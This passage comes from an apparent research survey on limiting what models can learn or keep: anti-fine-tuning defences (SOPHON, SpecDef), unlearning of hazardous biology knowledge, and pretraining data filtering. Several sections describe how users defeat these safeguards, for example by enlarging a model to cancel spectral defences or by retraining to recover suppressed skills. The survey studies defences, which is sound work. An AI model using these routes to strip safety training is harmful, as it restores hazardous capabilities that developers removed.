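The MNIST experiment used ten yes-or-no tasks, one for each digit, and tested all 90 ordered pairs. The method succeeded on every pair. On average, the condition number for B rose 6.3-fold and the condition number for A fell to 15% of its original value. The two tasks in each pair must have used different selections of images, because the ratio would have been exactly 1 with the same images.

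They also tested deep networks, although the theory doesn't cover them. A was ImageNet. B was either Stanford Cars, where the task is to identify a car's model, or Country211, where the task is to identify the country where a photograph was taken. They immunized only the last part of each network. The changes in the table are relative to the original network, not to raw inputs.

| Network and B | Condition number for B | Condition number for A | Accuracy on A, before → after |
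|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18, Cars | × 2.4 | × 0.70 | 68.2% → 62.4% |
| ResNet18, Country211 | × 3.3 | × 0.40 | 68.2% → 65.0% |
| ViT, Cars | × 7.9 | × 0.32 | 81.8% → 82.8% |
| ViT, Country211 | × 20.9 | × 0.70 | 81.8% → 83.2% |

The condition number for B rose much more on the vision transformer (ViT) than on the older ResNet18, and the ViT also gained accuracy on A. On ResNet18, the condition number only doubled or tripled, which is a modest obstacle given the loss of three to six points on A. Zheng and colleagues also trained probes on the Cars images, and their immunized networks learned more slowly than those from the competing methods. These tests kept the feature extractor fixed, so they don't show what happens when a user retrains the whole network.

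### The limits of slowing things down

Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, consider users who retrain any part of a network. The sharpest curvature of the loss limits how large a training step can be, and they prove that the largest singular value of a layer's weight matrix can force this curvature up. Their method, SpecDef, multiplies some of these singular values by a large number and compensates elsewhere, so the model's outputs stay almost the same but training becomes unstable.

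It works well against a user who doesn't try to get around it. An 8-billion-parameter language model broke down in training in every run of the main tests with a multiplier of one million, and a 20-billion-parameter model did so with a multiplier of only 10,000. The smaller model's scores on standard benchmarks changed by about a point at most.

But Rosati and colleagues acknowledge that SpecDef prevents training on all distributions, including harmless ones, so it fails the trainability condition regardless of how similar A and B are. They suggest that later methods could restrict the effect to particular distributions by aligning those distributions with particular singular values, as Zheng and colleagues do. For linear features and a linear probe, R would then limit how selective such a method could be.

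The paper's main theorems are about a user who understands the defence. Under standard assumptions, including bounded inputs and activation functions that don't amplify them, only the weight matrices can raise the curvature without limit. The user can reduce their largest singular value from M to the k-th root of M by making the model about k times as large. A value of 100 million falls to 10,000 when the model doubles in size, and to 100 when it quadruples.

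So the owner's effort has quickly diminishing returns. In a test on a language model with 360 million parameters, multipliers of 100,000, one million and ten million forced the user to enlarge the model by factors of about four, six and ten. At the largest multiplier, each training step took 7.5 seconds instead of 2.7. This slowdown might discourage a hobbyist, but a well-funded group could easily handle it.

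The theorem covers methods that slow training by increasing the loss's curvature. The θ in the two-number example instead flattens the loss in one direction, but Rosati and colleagues report that methods which flatten the loss are even easier to defeat. They conclude that controlling the speed of training can't provide security against a determined user. It may still prevent accidents, such as a company unintentionally removing a model's safety training while adapting the model to its own data.

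### Accuracy after retraining

*SOPHON* takes the more direct approach of simulating the user's retraining in advance. In each round, it fine-tunes a copy of the model on B for up to 50 steps, with randomly chosen settings, and records the copy's performance after each step. It then adjusts the original weights so that future fine-tuned copies would do worse on B. Between rounds, it trains normally on A to preserve accuracy there.

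The main test used the ten ImageNet categories as A and CIFAR-10 as B. Each retrained model in the table had 20 passes through the data from B.

| Model | Accuracy on A before retraining | Accuracy on B after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| New model, trained from scratch | – | 62.7% |
| Original | 99.6% | 84.8% |
| Non-transferable learning | 90.2% | 84.4% |
| SOPHON | 96.2% | 15.2% |

Non-transferable learning barely reduced the head start here, even though the model's accuracy on B before retraining was 10.3%, about chance level. Wang and colleagues had changed the features as well as the answers to make this kind of recovery harder.

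SOPHON seems to have done far more than remove the head start. The 15.2% accuracy exaggerates the protection, though, because a user could have reached 62.7% without the model. The protection was also temporary in some settings. With three other standard training methods, accuracy was still rising after 20 passes, and 30 more passes raised it to averages of 50%, 76% and 79%. According to the paper, a persistent user could end up 10 to 13 points ahead of training from scratch, with ten times the effort, so part of the head start remained.

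Hong and colleagues tested five methods independently on CIFAR and STL, which have the same categories. Each user had a tenth as much data as the owner had trained on. An ordinary model scored 65.7% on B. The table gives the accuracy on B before retraining, then the highest accuracy any tested attack reached with each kind of data.

| Method | Before | Data from A | Labelled data from B | Unlabelled data from B |
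|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original non-transferable learning | 9.9% | 44.3% | 37.8% | 52.8% |
| CUTI-domain | 10.7% | 61.0% | 15.9% | 63.8% |
| H-NTL | 9.9% | 63.7% | 53.3% | 42.1% |
| SOPHON | 24.8% | 60.1% | 72.9% | 56.7% |
| CUPI-domain | 11.3% | 60.6% | 58.4% | 43.6% |

The results for users who had only data from A are the most informative, because these users had no examples of B and couldn't have trained a model for it from scratch in the usual way. Any accuracy they recovered on B must have come from skill that the model still had or could get from A. For four of the five methods, their accuracy came within six points of the ordinary model's, so the restrictions had apparently hidden the skill without removing it.

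Users who retrain a model restricted with CUTI-domain on labelled data from B reach only 15.9% accuracy, but they could have reached 63.8% by ignoring the labels. Resistance to one way of retraining is therefore weak evidence of resistance in general. It would have been useful to compare the result with labels to a model trained from scratch on the same small sample, since part of that accuracy may not come from the restricted model.

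Results for language models are similar. Rosati and colleagues used material about hazardous biology to retrain models protected by ten earlier methods, including representation noising. Under at least one setting, every method let the model pass 60% accuracy on a related test within an average of about 130 steps, and most took fewer than 50. An unrestricted model needed as few as 10. In *A Few Steps Further*, Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026) found that resistance eroded in all 72 of their runs on defended language models when harmful fine-tuning continued for longer, although one defence kept harmfulness low throughout on one of the four models.

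Suppression during initial training may do more to hinder retraining. In *DETER*'s tests, increasing suppression at first raised the amount of medical text a user needed to match a model trained without any filtering, with little harm to general performance. Beyond a certain point, further increases mostly harmed general performance. The trade-off improved as models grew, which is encouraging for owners, but the tests show only that retraining takes more data, not that it is permanently blocked.

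### Does resistance depend on the distance between domains?

No study seems to have measured the distance between A and B for many pairs and compared it with how well a restriction survives retraining. The existing results offer only indirect evidence.

*SOPHON* kept A fixed and tried five choices of B, three of them collections of objects and two of digits. Only the object collections resemble the ImageNet pictures. After 20 passes, accuracy on all five was between 8.8% and 19.6%, with no obvious effect of similarity. However, a detector could probably separate even the object collections from A quite well, and the experiments may have stopped too early for differences to appear.

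SOPHON did much worse in the independent test on CIFAR and STL, where accuracy on B was 72.9% after retraining. One possible reason is that these two domains share their categories, so the skill the owner had to keep was close to the skill the user wanted. In the original test, A and B mostly had different categories. But the two tests also used different networks, and Hong and colleagues note that SOPHON needs an extremely large amount of training, which their limit of 50 passes may not have provided. In their test, SOPHON had also lost 19 points on A before retraining.

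A quick check of the linear theory would be to compute R for each of the 90 pairs of digit tasks from Zheng and colleagues and compare the measured ratio with R². If the ratio is far below R² on most pairs, the training method is leaving much of the available selectivity unused.

A test on deep networks would need to separately vary how easily a detector can tell the domains apart and how much skill they share. The grey-border design varies only how easily the domains can be told apart, since the digits are always the same. The artificial data in *Statistical mechanics of transfer learning in fully-connected networks in the proportional limit* could vary the shared skill, and an added marker like the border's brightness could make the domains easier or harder to tell apart. For each combination, the experimenter would train a restricted model that keeps its accuracy on A, count how many examples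 of B a user needs to match the original model, and compare this with training from scratch. If shared skill matters most, changing the marker should have a large effect on users who only query the model and very little on those who retrain it.

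## What happens when permitted and prohibited knowledge overlap in a language model?

A developer may want a language model that teaches ordinary biology but lacks knowledge that would help someone make a biological weapon. The second subject builds on the first, so the two share much of what a model has to know, even though a classifier can often tell a text about one from a text about the other.

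### From images to text

Most of the theory applies to language models if we treat each input as a prompt, meaning all the text the model receives before it answers, and each domain as a distribution over prompts. The joint error λ is usually small because a general-purpose model does well on both domains.

Error is harder to translate, because most questions have many acceptable answers. One substitute is a score, s(x), the probability that a grader would accept the model's answer to prompt x. For any fixed model,

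average of s on A − average of s on B ≤ total variation distance between A and B.

The argument about errors also applies to scores, so the earlier limit covers essays and computer code as well as labels, as long as the grader would score the same answer to the same prompt equally in both domains. A refusal counts as an answer with a score of 0.

In practice, researchers mostly use multiple-choice questions. *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024) introduced a widely used set of questions about knowledge that is related to weapons but not especially dangerous in itself. WMDP stands for Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy. Its makers withheld 122 biosecurity questions they considered too sensitive to publish. Two models had similar accuracy on the withheld and public questions, both before and after unlearning, which is training meant to remove knowledge from a finished model.

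A model can score well above chance on WMDP's biology questions without knowing any biology. Chance is 25% with four options, but O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, found that always choosing the longest answer gets 46%. WMDP comes with a collection of texts for models to unlearn, but *SHRED* (2026) found that for more than half of the cybersecurity questions, none of the longer keywords in the correct answer appear in that collection. A model that still answers those questions correctly after unlearning may have learned the answers elsewhere.

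The other common measure is the loss on text, measured in nats, which is low when the model predicts each next word well. Loss has no maximum, so the limit doesn't apply to it. Suppose a model recognises 1% of the words in B and gives them such low probabilities that each adds 40 nats. The average loss rises by 0.4 nats, even though the other 99% of its predictions are as good as before. A rise in loss is therefore convincing only if it is spread over many words.

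### When only the intent differs

A vaccine researcher and a would-be poisoner could send exactly the same question. Let A be the requests of people with harmless purposes and B the requests of people with harmful ones, and suppose that nobody's wording reveals their purpose. The two distributions then coincide, so no restriction based on the text alone can make the model less useful to one group than to the other. (If some people do reveal their purpose, the overlap is partial and the earlier calculation for mixed domains applies.)

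One way to separate the permitted domain, A, from the prohibited domain, B, is to restrict a subject instead of a purpose. B then includes every request about, say, a certain branch of virology, whoever sends it. This also prohibits a vaccine researcher's questions on that subject. Accuracy on A won't reflect this loss, because those questions no longer count as part of A.

Another way is to give the system more information, such as who is asking, so that the same question from two people becomes two different inputs. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) add a small module to the network for each sensitive subject, such as virology or nuclear physics. Text on virology always trains the virology module and only sometimes trains the shared part of the network. A company could then run the model with that module for approved users and without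 it for everyone else. O'Brien and colleagues suggest leaving the knowledge out of the model and letting only trusted users' sessions search a database that contains it.

Both approaches depend on checking users reliably, and neither works for weights that anyone can download. The developer can publish the model without the virology module, but then the vaccine researcher doesn't get the module either.

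### Scoring entanglement

In unlearning research, the forget set is the data to remove and the retain set is the data to keep. The two are entangled if they share structure inside the network. *What makes unlearning hard and what to do about it* (2024) proposed an entanglement score for classifiers. The score adds up how widely each set's features spread around their own average, then divides by how far the two averages lie from the overall average. It is high when the features are widely spread relative to the distance between the two averages. Unlike maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) with a fixed kernel width, the score stays the same if all the features are multiplied by a constant.

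The paper compared forget sets with low, medium and high scores and found that unlearning worked less well as the score rose. For methods that train the network to misclassify the forget set, it suggests this happens because the network also starts to misclassify retained examples with nearly the same features.

*Instance-Level Difficulty* (2024) objects that averages may fail to capture entanglement. Suppose every retained example has a feature value of 0, while half of the forgotten examples have −1 and half have 1. Both averages are 0, so the score is infinite, yet a detector can separate the two sets perfectly. A high score therefore doesn't show that two domains are too similar to separate.

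Another weakness of comparing different forget sets is that they may also differ in difficulty or in how well the model learned them. Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt (2026), in *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning*, avoided this by keeping the data fixed and varying the model. They trained six 254-million-parameter language models on English Wikipedia. The forget set was biology, about 3.7% of the text.

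Wybitul and colleagues varied the entanglement with selective gradient masking, a method that Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Beyond Data Filtering*. It reserves a small part of the network for biology and lets biology articles update only that part. The six models were trained with masking for between none and all of their steps. With more masking, the features of biology moved further from those of other subjects, as measured by the entanglement score, MMD and a version of the Wasserstein distance. Wybitul and colleagues first scaled every list of features to the same length, so larger features alone can't explain the MMD figures.

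They then applied three unlearning methods to each model and compared the damage to the retained subjects once loss on biology had risen by 0.4 nats. Two of the methods did about a quarter as much damage to the least entangled models as to the ordinary model. The third did about 1.3 times as much damage to the ordinary model as to the least entangled ones, a difference within the margin of error. The results were less consistent for medicine, chemistry and environmental science, the permitted subjects closest to biology. One method again did about a quarter as much damage to the least entangled models, the second showed a weaker difference in the same direction, and the third showed no clear pattern.

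All six models were trained on the same articles, so the distance between the domains can't explain the fourfold difference. Wybitul and colleagues acknowledge that masking may have changed other things besides entanglement. But whatever the exact cause, much of the damage those two methods did to an ordinary model was avoidable.

### Losses close to the target

In *RippleBench* (2025), Rinberg, Shilov and colleagues measured how the damage changes with distance from the target. They took 584 topics from the WMDP biology questions, found the 1,000 most closely related Wikipedia articles for each, and had a language model write questions about them. For influenza, the articles range from other flu viruses to herd immunity to unrelated subjects. They measured similarity mainly by the cosine of the angle between vectors that summarize the articles. When paid volunteers compared a very close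 topic with a distant one, they agreed with the ranking 85–97% of the time.

Researchers tested eight unlearning methods on Llama3-8B-Instruct, a language model with 8 billion parameters. The original model was about equally accurate at all distances from the target topic. After unlearning, accuracy fell most near the target, and with nearly all methods the drop shrank with distance. Not all of the drop is collateral damage, since the model's owner would want to remove some of the nearest topics too.

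The amount of damage varied widely by method, even on the same model and subjects, which suggests that much of it comes from the method. With ELM, accuracy recovered smoothly with distance from the target, while TAR and GradDiff caused steep losses at every distance. Part of the difference may reflect how strongly each method removes knowledge, though, because methods that lowered accuracy more near the target also tended to lower it more far away.

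The questions are also flawed, because the correct answer is C 44% of the time and A only 10% of the time. Rinberg and colleagues argue that this imbalance doesn't affect comparisons with the original model, but it could if unlearning makes a model favour one letter. A model that always answered C would appear to have retained far more knowledge than one that always answered A.

In *PreUnlearn*, Su, Shah and Le (2026) grouped Wikipedia passages into ten subjects and had models unlearn 100 small sets of passages in turn. The table gives results for Llama-3.1-8B with gradient ascent, which raises the loss on the passages being unlearned and does nothing to protect other knowledge.

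| Passages tested | Perplexity after ÷ before | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forget set | 4.97 | 61.4% | 52.1% |
| Same subject | 3.49 | 57.9% | 54.3% |
| Other subjects | 2.31 | 59.0% | 56.2% |

The damage declines with distance from the forgotten material, but it is nearly as large on unrelated subjects as on the same subject. Overlapping knowledge can't easily explain why forgetting passages about one subject harms all the others, which looks more like a general weakening of the model. Two gentler methods raised perplexity by at most 65%, even on the forget set, and the damage still declined with distance on average.

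Su and colleagues also tried to predict the damage from properties of the texts. For gradient ascent on Llama, their best predictor explained 82% of the variation when tested on subjects left out of its training, and the best result on a final unseen subject was 71%. The most useful inputs were comparisons between the forget set and the test set, including the distance between their average features. Distance therefore predicts damage well for a given method, but a better method might do less damage.

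Other papers find the same pattern with different measures. In *GONE* (2026), answer probabilities after unlearning were about ten percentage points lower for the retained facts most similar to the forgotten ones than for the least similar. *What Should LLMs Forget* (2026) finds that a model's answers change more on retained examples whose features are close to those of the forget set, and proposes training more often on those examples to protect them.

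The usual tests may also miss some of the damage. *Probing Knowledge Holes in Unlearned LLMs* (2025) tests models with open-ended questions about harmless topics that share words or ideas with the forget set, and warns that multiple-choice tests may overstate how much a model has kept.

### Leaving the knowledge out

Developers can also remove text about B before training, as Moonshot did with security-related data. This tends to resist fine-tuning better than unlearning does.

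O'Brien and colleagues trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. Their stricter filter removed every document with at least two terms from a list of sensitive words, about 8.4% of the documents in the main stage of training. Accuracy fell to chance on a version of the WMDP biology test in which the model never sees the answer options together. They judged closeness to the filtered material only by subject, counting high-school and college biology as near and 53 subjects outside biology as distant. Filtering had only minor effects on general knowledge, with no apparent net loss outside biology.

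However, they left virology and medical genomics out of the near group because both overlap so much with WMDP. These may be the permitted subjects in which filtering removes the most knowledge. The result shows that a model can keep most of its college biology without the WMDP material, but it doesn't show how much less useful the model would be to a virologist.

Chen, Tucker and colleagues at Anthropic removed harmful information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from pretraining data (*Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, 2025). The model's accuracy on a test of harmful capabilities fell by 33% relative to the chance baseline, and it kept its useful capabilities. A filter that spares nearby subjects may therefore also leave much of the prohibited knowledge in place.

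In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) looked more closely at the boundary, with medicine as the prohibited subject and biology as the closest permitted one. Again, they judged closeness only by subject. They trained models with up to 1.8 billion parameters. After filtering, the largest model scored at about chance level on two medical exams. It lost a little accuracy on biology and none on other sciences or on subjects outside science.

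They also compared removing whole documents with removing only the medical words and phrases (tokens) inside them. With the second method, an article about growing vegetables indoors that mentions food poisoning once would lose only that phrase. In tests that removed between 3% and 50% of all tokens, removing tokens individually consistently preserved more biology knowledge than removing documents, for the same loss of medical knowledge. So some of the damage near the boundary came from removing more text than necessary.

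Shilov and colleagues kept all the text but confined what the model learned from biology articles to a removable part of the network. They trained a 254-million-parameter model on Wikipedia with selective gradient masking, then set the parameters in that part to zero. For comparison, they trained one model without the biology articles and another that also lacked medicine, chemistry and environmental science.

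The masked model was worse at biology than either of the filtered models. On the three neighbouring subjects, it did better than the model filtered to remove all four subjects, but worse than the one filtered to remove only biology. At any given level of performance on the neighbouring subjects, masking removed more biology knowledge than either filter. Masking reduced performance on general knowledge by about as much as a 5% cut in training compute would. The higher loss on biology was spread over many words, so it wasn't due to a few absurd predictions. The models were small, and the tests measured only how well they predict text.

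### Does the overlap shrink in larger models?

Filtering weakens larger models more on the removed subjects, even though larger models generalize better and might be expected to be harder to restrict. Kawamura and colleagues also cited generalization to explain why their vision-language model kept recognising drawn objects. Roland and colleagues trained models with 50 million to 5 billion parameters and found that, as size increased, the difference between filtered and unfiltered models widened on the removed subjects but stayed small on the retained ones. Rathi and Radford found that their largest model with token filtering predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the compute.

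In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) filtered viral proteins, the prohibited domain, from the training data of models that predict the building blocks of proteins instead of words. The strictest filter also removed other proteins with similar sequences. Filtering changed the loss on non-viral proteins by no more than 0.008 nats at any model size, while it raised the loss on viral proteins by about 0.4 nats at 650 million parameters. These domains seem to separate unusually well, so the result may be less reassuring for domains that overlap more.

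But the gap grew partly because the unfiltered models improved so quickly. Between 8 million and 3 billion parameters, the filtered models improved 36% as much as the unfiltered ones at predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins, presumably by learning rules that apply to all proteins. Safety depends on how capable the filtered model is, and that can increase even as the gap widens.

### How much of the loss is unavoidable?

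Comparing an unlearned model with one retrained without the forget set helps explain why performance drops on retained examples. A drop that also appears in the retrained model probably comes from the missing data, while one that appears only after unlearning comes from the unlearning method. *Forgetting Has Neighbors* (2026) makes this comparison for image classifiers and finds that several methods harm performance on examples near the forget set where retraining would preserve it.

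The model that Shilov and colleagues trained without biology articles provides the same kind of reference for text. It did worse than an unfiltered model on medicine, chemistry and environmental science, even though it had slightly more training on those subjects in place of biology. This is good evidence that removing biology makes a model worse at related subjects, which it evidently learns about partly from biology articles. Rathi and Radford's model became slightly worse at biology when they removed medicine, which fits this, though their filter may also have removed some biology by mistake.

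The loss on neighbouring subjects comes from removing knowledge instead of guarding it. Owners accept this loss mainly because users who have the weights can remove a guard. The exact limit for users who query the model doesn't require the loss, since putting a detector in front of an unfiltered model could avoid it.

*How Hard Can It Be?* (2026) derives a condition under which no single update to a model's weights can both forget enough and keep enough, so some loss on the retain set is unavoidable. This is clearly true if the forget and retain sets are identical. In less extreme cases, the condition shows that the next update must reduce performance on the retain set, but a model trained differently from the start might still meet both targets.

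Researchers could use existing materials to better separate the unavoidable loss of permitted knowledge from the avoidable loss. O'Brien and colleagues released both filtered and unfiltered models, and Rinberg and colleagues released questions at graded distances from the WMDP topics. Comparing the models' answers to these questions would show how far the loss from filtering extends, including into virology. If unlearning removed the same amount of prohibited knowledge from a similar model but caused a larger loss, the extra loss would probably be due to the method.

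Overlap can also let prohibited knowledge survive filtering. Roland and colleagues trained a small model on children's stories with certain themes removed. On one removed theme, it did as well as an ordinary model that was 65% of the way through training, because all the stories share so much language. O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models had lost the removed facts but could still understand them well enough to answer questions when the prompt included a passage containing the answer.

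Whether filtering training data can block a capability depends on how much of the necessary knowledge appears only in the removed text. If a necessary step appears only there, removing the text blocks the capability and has little effect on permitted uses. If every step also appears in permitted text, a capable enough model could work out how to combine them, and filtering could prevent this only by removing permitted text too. Tests of recalled facts and predicted text provide little evidence of which case applies to a dangerous capability.
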